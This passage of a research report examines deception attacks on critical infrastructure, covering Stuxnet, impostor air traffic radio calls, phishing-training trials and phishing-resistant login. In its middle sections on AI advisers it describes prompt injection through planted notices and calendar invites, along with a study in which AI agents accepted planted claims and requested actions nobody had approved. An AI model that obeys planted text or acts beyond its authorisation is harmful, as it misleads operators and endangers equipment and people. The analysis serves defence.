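Many accounts say that Stuxnet also replayed readings during its later attack, which changed the speed of the rotors, but Langner calls this a misconception. In 2009 the software began raising the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It suspended the controller's normal program during these changes, and any display would have kept showing the last reading, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. Staff could probably have heard the change if they had taken off their ear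 protection.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage the attacks did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in the winter of 2009–10. But it reports that as many as 10 per cent of centrifuges could fail in a year. Langner also accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. The code proves that the attackers built a way to deceive the operators, but not how well the deception worked.

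False readings can also prompt operators to act. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* describes a scenario in which an attacker who controls only a few devices sends forged readings to the control room, and the operators overload a power line while correcting a problem that doesn't exist. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a related scenario in its *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information*. In that scenario, false timestamps distort the software's estimate of the state of the grid, which sets off unnecessary automatic protective measures without deceiving a person.

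To falsify a reading, an attacker must first tamper with a sensor, a controller or the connection between them. Because this form of deception depends on technical attack, it gives little support to the forecast that attackers will turn from systems to people.

### False instructions

An attacker can give a false instruction without breaking into anything. On 27 October 2016, a Boeing 737 was about 200 feet above the ground on its approach to Melbourne Airport when an impostor with a radio told the crew to "go around", meaning to abandon the landing. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Unlawful communications, Melbourne area, Victoria, September to November 2016*, the crew could see no reason for the instruction but thought that questioning it at such a low height might create more confusion. They had begun to climb when the real air traffic controller told them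 they were still cleared to land. They completed the go-around and later landed safely.

The same man also broadcast false emergencies. The first that day occupied air traffic control and the maritime rescue authority for 33 minutes. An hour later, he broadcast another using the registration of a real aircraft. This made his story more plausible, but staff disproved it in three minutes because they could ask the aircraft's crew. The New Daily's *Melbourne Airport hoax caller spared jail for fake transmissions to passenger planes* (2019) reports that he was a former baggage handler and avoided jail after pleading guilty to charges that included endangering aircraft.

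Aviation is especially open to deception because ordinary air traffic radio has no way to verify who is speaking. *Unauthorised Use of ATC Frequency*, a page in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists possible signs of an impostor, such as mistakes in standard phrases, instructions that don't fit the situation, and silence when a pilot questions them. AirlineGeeks' *‘Malicious’ Radio Transmissions Heard During Aircraft Emergency* (2025) describes a false "go around" instruction at Cincinnati in April 2025. One crew said they had clearly heard it, but the air traffic controller denied giving it and nobody acted on it.

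AI could remove some of these signs. The DEF CON talk *Voice Cloning Air Traffic Control* (2025) argued that consumer equipment can now copy an air traffic controller's voice convincingly, and that the poor sound of aviation radio adds to the risk. In Melbourne, managers played staff recordings of the impostor so that they would recognise him, but this would be little use against someone who could change voices at will. There is no publicly known case of an attacker using a cloned voice to direct an aircraft.

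In swatting, a hoaxer calls emergency services with a false report of a shooting or a bomb so that armed police rush to an address. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoaxers increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make these calls more believable. This is the clearest real example of AI being used to make an authorised person take a harmful action, although hoaxers were deceiving dispatchers long before AI.

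A careful dispatcher may be right to act on a doubtful call. Let p be the chance that the call is genuine, L the loss from ignoring a genuine one, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is the better choice if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If ignoring a real emergency is 99 times as harmful as responding to a hoax, the dispatcher should respond whenever the chance that the call is genuine exceeds 1 per cent. The Melbourne crew faced a similar choice, since an unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and time, while landing on a blocked runway could kill everyone on board. Impostors can exploit this by asking for something that seems like a precaution.

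A false order to a power company would be harder to disguise as a precaution. Suppose someone imitating the regional grid's dispatcher calls a local control room during a heatwave, says that a line is close to failing, and orders the operator to disconnect a substation. The operator would probably repeat the order back, as North American rules generally require. That protects against mishearing, but the impostor would confirm the order. None of the scenarios in NERC's long list includes an impostor giving a spoken order.

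The operator may speak to the real dispatcher every day, so a cloned voice would be more useful here than in a call to a large company's help desk. The attacker would also need to know the names of the equipment, perhaps from stolen diagrams. The operator's display might still show that the line was carrying a normal load. To make the display match the call, the attacker would again have to break into a system.

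*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) uses the term "decision compression" for an attacker's use of haste to reduce the time and channels a victim has for checking. The paper is mainly conceptual and promotes its author's own defence method, but the idea applies well to control rooms. Pilots at 200 feet have seconds to decide, and a grid operator may have minutes. An attacker wouldn't need to invent the urgency during a real storm or heatwave.

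A false signal can also stop a service without deceiving anyone. In August 2023, unauthorised emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions of Poland (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023). Police arrested two suspects and seized radio equipment (The Record, *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*). This was a technical attack because the signal makes trains brake automatically. It would have been social engineering if the attackers had instead tricked drivers into stopping by giving them a spoken order.

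### False messages to the public

Electricity companies sometimes offer discounts to customers who use power when demand is low. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if an attacker sent fake discount notices that moved demand into the busiest hours. The attacker would need no access to the grid or to anyone's account.

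In one study, 5,124 people recruited through an online job marketplace saw a message offering half-price electricity from 8 pm to 10 pm. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message to friends. The message came from either a stranger or a friend, and some versions contained a link. People were more willing to follow messages without a link, which are also harder to recognise as phishing.

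Since people often overstate what they would do, the researchers converted the ratings into probabilities in three ways. A rating of 5 became 50 per cent in the most generous version, 25 per cent in the middle one and 12.5 per cent in the most cautious. They then simulated how the message would spread through social networks of a million people. If the attacker first reached 30 per cent of the population, between 9.4 and 26.8 per cent followed the fake offer.

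A second simulation modelled Greater London's power grid. The real layout is secret, so the team assumed that power lines follow the roads and connected every building to one of nine substations. A line switched off if its load rose more than 10 per cent above the normal peak, and everything beyond it lost power. With electric cars in 15 per cent of homes, between 5.6 and 100 per cent of residents lost power, depending on how many people followed the fake offer.

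The spare capacity of the lines mattered at least as much as the persuasiveness of the message. When 17 per cent of people followed the offer and 20 per cent of homes had electric cars, 35.4 per cent of consumers lost power if the lines could carry 10 per cent more than the normal peak. That share fell to 5.9 per cent with 15 per cent spare capacity and to 1.4 per cent with 20 per cent. A grid company can therefore do a lot to prevent such a blackout by adding line capacity, without teaching anyone to recognise fake messages, although Raman and colleagues consider public awareness more realistic because new lines are expensive.

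The study has four limitations that its authors acknowledge:

- People may not do what they say in a survey.
- The simulation treats every building as a home and leaves out shops, factories and hospitals.
- The power company doesn't react as demand rises.
- The results don't apply to homes where software schedules the appliances.

The assumption about spare capacity is also severe, because it applies to the whole city on an evening when the grid is already heavily loaded. The attacker would also have to send perhaps 2.7 million messages in London without the phone companies blocking them or the grid operator warning the public. The study shows such a blackout is possible under bad conditions, but gives little idea of how likely it is. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* makes a similar argument about road traffic.

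AI would add little to this attack, since the attacker could send the same short notice to every customer. It might help more with writing individual messages to owners of electric cars, but nobody has tested that.

### Why operators follow a machine's advice

Most of the experiments on automation bias, which CISA and its partners warn about, are older than today's AI and concern simpler aids.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to notice changes on their instruments. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed 59 per cent of the changes the aid failed to point out, whereas students without the aid noticed 97 per cent. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted the aid.

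Professionals make the same mistakes. In a flight simulator, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave 25 airline pilots a false automatic warning of an engine fire, and nearly all of those who responded shut the engine down. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not appeared. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

The effect was smaller in a process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). They had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Most didn't check its advice fully, but only about a fifth followed a wrong diagnosis. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly. Automation bias therefore varies a great deal with the task and the person's experience, so the 65 per cent figure isn't a reliable estimate for a water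 plant.

An experiment with radiologists comes closer to an attack because the researchers deliberately gave them some wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

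PNNL, a US government laboratory, studies grid operators in a simulated control room, which would be a good place to run a similar test with a manipulated AI adviser. A modern language model's fluent explanations could make operators either more trusting or better able to spot faulty reasoning.

A more accurate adviser may even make an attack easier to hide. If an operator gets 20 recommendations per shift and 99.9 per cent are right, the operator will see a wrong one every 50 shifts on average and will have little practice at rejecting advice. That accuracy rate also applies only to ordinary conditions. An attacker can choose the timing and subject of the bad advice, so an adviser that is almost always right about worn bearings may still be wrong during an attack.

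### How an attacker could use an AI adviser

An attacker can corrupt an adviser by falsifying the readings it works from, as Stuxnet did with the alarms at Natanz, or by tampering with the data it learned from. In a hypothetical case from NERC, poisoned training data make an AI system raise and lower the voltage of several transformers until the grid becomes unstable and some customers have to lose power. That system acts on its own, whereas a similar fault in an adviser would affect the equipment only if an operator accepted the advice.

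Advisers built on language models are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose the water plant's adviser searches maintenance records and suppliers' notices whenever an alarm sounds. Planted text in a notice might lead it to describe a real alarm as a known sensor fault. The operator would not see the notice, only an explanation from a tool that had been right all year. Training operators to recognise phishing would not help, because no suspicious message would reach them.

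This example is conjecture, and there is no publicly known case of prompt injection misleading the operator of a power or water system. In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated the method on a consumer product, Google's Gemini assistant, by planting instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant opened window shutters and switched on a boiler in a flat. Google has since strengthened its defences. A home boiler is far less protected than a dosing pump, but the experiment shows that planted text can have a physical effect if an AI agent controls equipment.

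False information may also pass through several AI systems before it reaches a person. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had AI agents prepare briefings from each other's reports, some of which rested on a single unsupported claim. The agents treated such claims as verified 75 per cent of the time when one publisher supplied the reports and 78 per cent when several did, which is no clear difference. The agents repaired 36 of 63 reports when a correction named the later reports that had relied on the false one, and 16 of 63 when it did not.

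Boots used one small model and an office task, so its rates are weak evidence about a control room. But an operator could face the same problem if an AI adviser cited three reports that an alarm was false and all three came from one planted notice. Agents in the experiment also requested actions that nobody had approved, but a gateway outside the AI blocked every such request.

### Whether deceiving an AI is social engineering

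Boots argues that AI agents can be socially engineered, and calls it "synthetic social engineering" when an attacker uses misleading social cues to make an agent depart from its authorised task. A message may claim to come from a manager, or say that several colleagues have already agreed. Attackers who call help desks use the same tactics. The messages are written in ordinary language, and there may be no programming error to patch. As more companies give AI agents help-desk work, the same false story could be told to a person or an agent, and it would be odd to call it social engineering only when the target is a person.

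On the other hand, the agent isn't a person, and much of social engineering exploits fear, helpfulness and respect for authority. Some prompt injections use no persuasion, only hidden commands or strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on thousands, while two people may respond differently to the same story. Computer security also has an older term for a program tricked into misusing its authority, the "confused deputy", which doesn't rely on a comparison with human psychology.

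The definition of social engineering should keep its human victim when the question is whether people are the weak link. If planted text makes an AI agent open a valve by itself, the attack exploits a weakness in the system, and no employee could have prevented it by being more careful. If the text makes an AI adviser mislead an operator, the attacker has deceived a person through the AI. Breach statistics that counted both as social engineering would make staff look responsible for attacks that never involved them. Boots's term is still useful to people who test AI agents, since it reminds them to try false authority and false agreement as well as hidden commands.

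### AI as a check on readings and requests

AI can also help operators notice deception by comparing far more readings than a person can and looking for physically impossible combinations. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 500 square metres, and its meters show 300 cubic metres flowing in each hour and 200 flowing out. The level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If the display shows the same level after two hours, at least one of the readings is wrong.

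Such a check can be simple. Real sensor readings vary slightly, but Stuxnet's loop would have repeated the same 21 seconds of readings about 171 times an hour, and a program that checks for exact repetition should have detected it. The check would have been less useful against the later attack on rotor speed, because a constant reading was normal there. A model that takes only numbers as input is immune to planted text, although false numbers can still make its output wrong.

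The check needs readings that the attacker doesn't control. At Natanz, the software alarms received the same false data as the operators, and a modern AI system with the same inputs would have had the same difficulty detecting the attack. Langner describes how the attackers also dealt with the other pressure sensors that could have revealed the change. Readings from a separate vibration sensor with its own connection would have been harder to falsify.

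AI could also check requests, for example by warning the operator that a line the caller describes as overloaded is carrying only 40 per cent of its limit. But false requests are rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one request in 100,000 is false, and the AI catches 99 per cent of false requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. It would then flag about 1,000 genuine requests for every false one it caught. Many of these false alarms would come during emergencies, when genuine requests are most unusual and delay is most dangerous.

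Operators might also take the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. The students in Skitka's experiment missed far more changes when they had an aid to detect them, so an AI check could leave a plant less protected if staff stopped doing their own checks. At a water plant, staff can still test a sample of the treated water by hand in a few minutes, and neither a caller nor someone who has altered the display can change the result.

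## What staff training and the detection of fakes achieve

Most security training asks staff to work out whether a caller is an impostor, which an operator who tests the treated water by hand doesn't need to do. Staff usually take a course once a year, and between courses the security team sends them simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake, a method researchers call embedded training.

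Early studies gave some support to the idea that training helps people resist phishing, but many were small. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists one with 36 participants in which embedded training helped, and one with 40 in which a game helped but standard teaching material didn't. Larger trials on employees at work have been much less encouraging.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

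The most informative trial took place in a hospital system, which is critical infrastructure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed the responses of 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Between January and October 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email, from a set of ten, every month for eight months. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

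The hospital system randomly divided staff into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. People in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups saw a page of advice or a question-and-answer exercise, which was either general or explained the email they had just clicked on. Different sets of staff received the emails in different orders, so that low click rates on an easily spotted email late in the trial wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

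Everyone also had to take an annual course, much of it about social engineering. Staff who had finished it in the past month failed about as often as staff who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. If what people learn from such courses fades within months, as earlier research suggested, the recent trainees should have clicked less. Because the course was compulsory, there was no untrained group, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit that never fades.

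Embedded training helped slightly. After allowing for differences between emails, months and people's earlier failures, the odds of failure were 9.5 per cent lower in the trained groups. Their average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes this as a 2 per cent cut in the likelihood of clicking, which makes the effect sound smaller than it was.

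The table gives failure rates for seven of the ten emails. The last column is a simple average of the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
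| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected failure rates far more than the training did. Across all staff, failure rates ran from 1.8 per cent for the Outlook email to 30.8 per cent for the one about holidays. The holiday email, an ordinary message sent to thousands of people, got about three times the click rate of the AI-personalised emails in Braunschweig, although the two workforces differ. A security team could make its staff look much better from one year to the next by sending fakes that are easier to spot. By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

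One reason for the weak effect is that few staff read the training material. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Depending on the type of training, between 37 and 51 per cent of sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though browser software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Staff completed 23 per cent of first sessions and 24 per cent of later ones, so the low rate isn't simply a result of their tiring of the material.

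Another reason is that only people who clicked saw any training. If a third of a trained group had seen a training page before the average email arrived, a fall of 1.7 points across the group would mean a fall of about 5 points among those who had seen it, because the rest had learned nothing from it. The page may therefore have a larger effect on those who see it than the group average, but an employer who runs such a programme still gets only the 1.7-point fall.

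The best result came from the interactive exercises. People who completed one had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than people who were offered one but didn't complete it. This may be only because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the static pages did no better than those who didn't. But answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the end of a page, so people who finish exercises may differ from people who finish pages.

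### Reminders and warnings

In another large trial, training seems to have done harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial in which 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance, transport and IT services company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half.

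False confidence is one possible explanation. Among employees who remembered the training page in a later survey, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of being reminded. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Some of those who failed saw a training page, others got only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again, and a control group got neither. Among people who had failed at least once, 7.9 per cent of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who saw the training and 1.5 per cent of those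 who got the warning. These were only about ten, one and two people respectively, too few to show whether training or warning worked better. On repeated clicks, however, the warned group did significantly better than the trained one.

This is probably because people benefit from being reminded that phishing exists. In interviews, most employees who had seen the training page said they hadn't read it, and those who had read it said they already knew the rules. They had fallen for the emails because they were busy. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement, and rewards for reporting phishing didn't increase reports.

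Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better. In the 2021 study, the third of staff who saw no warning on the simulated emails clicked 3,964 times, the third who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and the third who saw a detailed one clicked 1,289 times. The extra detail made no significant difference, so a short notice that an email looks suspicious may be enough.

That result probably overstates how well warnings work, because they appeared only on the simulated emails and staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real system would also have to identify an email as suspicious before it could attach a warning. The security systems in Braunschweig missed nearly all the phishing emails, so almost nobody there would have seen a warning.

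### The case for training

The most favourable recent result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of these emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter.

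The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the success rate of individual emails ranged from 0 to 36 per cent, so a weaker mix of emails later in the year could explain some of the fall. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 per cent of people who failed once never failed again, but this could happen even if nobody had learned anything. If everyone received ten emails and always had the average 5.1 per cent chance of failing each one, 78 per cent of those who failed at all would fail only once.

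*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of clicking on a simulated phishing email from differences between the people who click and those who don't. It covers 19,341 employees of a large research university and 17 simulated campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. But a click and the training page that followed it also raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, when the training is meant to lower it.

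The content of the page seemed to matter. The increase largely disappeared after pages that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged staff to report suspicious messages. However, each of the 17 pages was tied to one particular email and the pages were not randomly assigned, so the results are weak evidence for choosing a design. The finding about lasting differences is more useful to a utility. If the same few people keep clicking, the utility can give their accounts stronger protection instead of sending them on another course.

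AI can also write the training. Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training*, ran two studies with 480 people in all, who performed better after AI-written training than before it. Tailoring the material to each person's psychological profile brought no measurable advantage, while longer training helped a little. AI-written training could save a small utility the cost of buying a course, but it wouldn't solve the problem of getting busy people to read the material, which the San Diego trial suggests is the main difficulty.

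### Why one click is so hard to prevent

Even training that works may not keep an attacker out, because the attacker may need only one click. If 100 people decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, at least one click is 99.997 per cent likely. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, to 8.3 per cent, the likelihood is still 99.98 per cent. For an even chance of no clicks, the rate would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent, less than half the rate for the least successful email in San Diego.

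The assumption that people click independently is unrealistic, because colleagues warn each other and a badly written email is less convincing to everyone. Suppose half of an attacker's emails each fool 2 per cent of people and the other half each fool 18 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that a given email gets at least one click from 100 people falls to about 93 per cent. If some people are consistently more likely to click than others, at least one click becomes slightly more likely for the same average rate. Neither effect changes the conclusion for a large organisation.

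Training makes more difference when an attacker has fewer people to deceive. At a water system with five employees, the same improvement would cut the chance of at least one click from 41 to 35 per cent. An attacker who needs the login of one particular engineer would have an 8.3 per cent chance instead of 10 per cent. Large organisations also gain something, because eight compromised accounts take less work to clean up than ten.

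### Reporting speed

If somebody is almost certain to click, the security team needs to find out quickly so that it can delete the email from other inboxes and reset the passwords of people who responded. Avoiding clicks is what Varian calls a weakest-link problem, because one careless person can undo everyone else's care. Reporting is closer to his best-shot case, since a single report can be enough to protect the rest of the staff.

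The 2021 study by Lain and colleagues provides the best evidence that staff can report suspicious emails quickly enough to help. The company studied gave its staff a button for reporting them. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. Over the last five months, their reports of real attacks led the company to identify 252 phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

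The reports didn't overwhelm the IT department. About two-thirds of them were accurate, and automatic analysis dealt with most of the rest, leaving roughly one or two emails a day for a person to check.

The researchers estimate that a phishing attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, and that one would arrive within five minutes "with high probability". The second claim is a little optimistic. If each report has a 10 per cent chance of arriving that fast, the chance that at least one does is 57 per cent with 8 reports and 93 per cent with 25.

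Small utilities would have to wait longer for a report. Staff in the study reported about 9 per cent of the simulated emails they received. At that rate, a water plant with 40 employees would have roughly a 31 per cent chance of a report within five minutes and a 74 per cent chance within half an hour. The plant would also need someone on duty to read the report.

AI may weaken this defence. The company found the rest of each campaign by searching for emails similar to the reported one, but an attacker can now send every employee a different message. One report might then not help the company find the others, unless the messages share a link or a sender. Another concern is that, in the survey by Francia and colleagues, people who wouldn't have clicked were less likely to report the more detailed emails.

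Faster reporting also hasn't been proven to reduce losses. The San Diego trial didn't measure reporting, and Lain's team measured how fast reports arrived but not how much damage they prevented. Still, for a utility's regular reminder to staff, "report anything odd, even if you have already clicked" is probably more useful than another list of spelling mistakes to look for.

### Training for phone calls

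Verizon compared simulated attacks by email and by phone, and found a median success rate of 1.4 per cent for email and closer to 2 per cent for voice calls and text messages, an increase of about 40 per cent. But the email figure comes from 8,395 campaigns and the phone figure from only 35, so a handful of unusual campaigns could have produced the difference. The phone figure also combines calls with texts, so it is a poor guide to calls alone. The email median is far below most of the San Diego rates, which again suggests that click rates depend heavily on how hard the test is.

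Verizon argues that a live conversation calls for a different kind of training, because the caller can answer objections and a help-desk agent's job is to be helpful. Agents need rules specific to their work, such as what they may reset and for whom. Warnings helped in the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, but the volunteers heard them shortly before the call, while a real agent may have heard one months earlier.

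### Recognising cloned voices and deepfakes

Training people to recognise synthetic voices or faces by ear or eye looks even less promising. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played participants recordings of real and cloned voices. Participants judged a clone and the real voice to belong to the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

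The first figure is more relevant to impersonation, because an attacker who copies an engineer's voice needs the copy to pass as the real voice. Colleagues who talk to the engineer every day might do better than strangers comparing recordings, but they would hear the voice over a phone line, perhaps during an emergency, and without being told that some voices were fake.

Results for other media are similar. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes was about 55.5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This average hides differences between good and bad fakes, and much of the research behind it tested older technology. Fakes have since improved, so the figure is more likely to overstate than understate people's accuracy with current ones.

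Software can detect traces that people miss, but it often does much worse outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older research collections. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic specialists, who can spend far longer on a recording than a help-desk agent can on a call.

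The drop makes sense because a detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Phone lines and video calls also compress sound and images, which can erase the traces. Filters that look for suspicious conversation instead of synthetic sound can also miss scams. According to Ashraf, popular safety filters flagged none of the scam dialogues in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

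Another approach is to label genuine recordings with their source. Ashraf cites NIST's finding that an incomplete or falsified label can make people distrust even authentic material more than they would without any label. During a blackout, an attacker might do as much harm by making staff doubt a real instruction as by inventing a false one.

Better deepfake detectors would still leave the help desk exposed, because they estimate whether a voice is synthetic, and the agent needs to know whether the caller is really the employee. The man who called Odido apparently used his own voice, and there is no sign that the Clorox caller used a synthetic one, so even a perfect detector would probably have passed both calls as genuine.

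## Safeguards that hold when someone has been deceived

Some controls work even if nobody suspects the caller, because they limit what a deceived person can give an attacker. An employee can't read out a login code if the system doesn't use them, and a help-desk agent can't reset an engineer's login alone if the reset needs someone else's approval.

### Tying a login to the genuine site

A six-digit code from an app or text message shows that the person typing it has the right phone, but not which site they are typing it into. An attacker can therefore build a copy of the water plant's login page and relay whatever the billing clerk enters. The clerk types a password, the copy sends it to the real site, the real site asks for a code, and the clerk enters that too. Such codes usually last at least 30 seconds, and software can relay one almost at once.

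Phishing-resistant login does not use a code. NIST's digital identity guidelines of July 2025 define it as login that keeps secrets from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. The best-known version follows two technical standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn, and uses a key, which may be a small device that plugs into a computer or a function of a phone or laptop.

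1. When the clerk registers the key on the genuine site, it creates a pair of linked numbers for that site's address. The site stores the public number, and the key keeps the private one.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser gives the key this challenge, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The key looks up the private number for that address and uses it to sign both.
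5. The site checks the signature with the public number and lets the clerk in.

In simplified form:

signature = Sign(private number, challenge + site address)

If the clerk instead lands on a copy of the site whose address adds "-helpdesk" to the plant's name, the key still protects the account. Scattered Spider has used addresses like this, according to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, last updated in July 2025. Even if the clerk is taken in, the browser gives the key the copy's address. The key has no private number for that address, so it signs nothing. Passing on a challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the address is still wrong. Telephoning the clerk doesn't help either, because the clerk has no code to read out.

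NIST also accepts a method that ties the signature to the encrypted connection itself, as US government smart cards do. It considers this method more secure because the method works even if an attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's address.

Attacks in the summer of 2022 provide unusually good evidence that physical security keys work. Attackers texted links to fake login pages to staff at many technology companies. At Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because every account needed a physical key. Twilio, a communications company hit by a very similar attack at about the same time, lost customer data. Researchers called the wider campaign 0ktapus, and the FBI and CISA list Oktapus among Scattered Spider's other names.

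Google reported in 2019, from research on its own users' accounts, that codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Google sells such keys, which gives it an interest in the result. Codes probably do worse now, because ready-made software for relaying them has spread since.

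Keys protect only the login itself. If an employee shares control of a computer with a fake IT worker, the intruder can use whatever the employee has already opened. Malicious software can also steal a session after a proper login. The most common gap may be the fallback. Many sites accept a code from users who say they don't have their key, and an attacker can ask for that code on a copy of the login page. A utility gets the full benefit of keys only if it switches the fallback off, and then anyone who loses a key has to call the help desk.

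### How account recovery undoes the protection

A caller who claims to have lost a key is asking the agent to register another. An attacker who succeeds doesn't have to break any cryptography, because the agent adds the attacker's key to the engineer's account. From then on, the site accepts the attacker as the engineer.

The FBI and CISA describe how Scattered Spider prepares for this call. In the early calls, its members only find out what steps a help desk requires for a reset. They then collect the answers for a particular employee from social media, leaked databases, commercial search tools and further calls to staff. They wait until the last call to ask for a new password or to have MFA moved to another device. A reset procedure therefore has to work against someone who already knows it, and knowing an employee's date of birth or manager's name is almost no evidence that the caller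 is that employee.

NIST wrote its guidelines for US federal agencies, but other organisations can use them. To recover an account that requires two factors, the user must do one of the following:

- present two recovery codes obtained in different ways, such as one printed earlier and one sent to a registered address
- present one recovery code and log in with a factor that still works
- prove their identity again

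A code sent by text or voice call expires after ten minutes, and one sent by email after 24 hours. The organisation must notify the account holder of every recovery. The rules also stop someone with only a password from adding a key to an account that already has stronger protection.

Two gaps remain. First, organisations may use another recovery method, such as a conversation with an agent, if they have analysed the risk and documented the method. Second, an account with the strongest level of login can have the same recovery requirements as one at the level below, unless the organisation originally checked the user's identity to the highest standard. A utility could therefore buy excellent keys but have a weak process for replacing them.

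The simplest remedy is to give everyone a second way to log in. NIST advises organisations to encourage users to keep at least two separate ones, so that losing one doesn't require account recovery. Fewer genuine calls about lost keys would also make a fraudulent one easier to notice.

### A reset procedure

A sound procedure for the remaining calls might look like this:

1. The agent records the request and checks whether anyone has recently been refused a reset for the same account.
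2. The agent hangs up and rings the employee on the number in the personnel record. The caller can't supply a different number, and a number changed within the past month doesn't count.
3. A second person approves the reset, normally the employee's manager. The agent finds the manager in the directory and never accepts a transfer from the caller.
4. The system notifies the employee through every registered channel and explains how to cancel.
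5. If the account can reach OT or change security settings, the reset waits 12 hours, unless the employee comes in with identification.
6. The employee receives a single-use code to register a new key, and the account has limited access until the manager confirms that all is well.

The agent doesn't treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity at any stage. NIST forbids using software voice comparison for logging in, so there is little reason to rely on a tired person's ability to recognize a voice. It allows facial recognition only with a physical device and a test for fakes, and an agent on a video call has neither.

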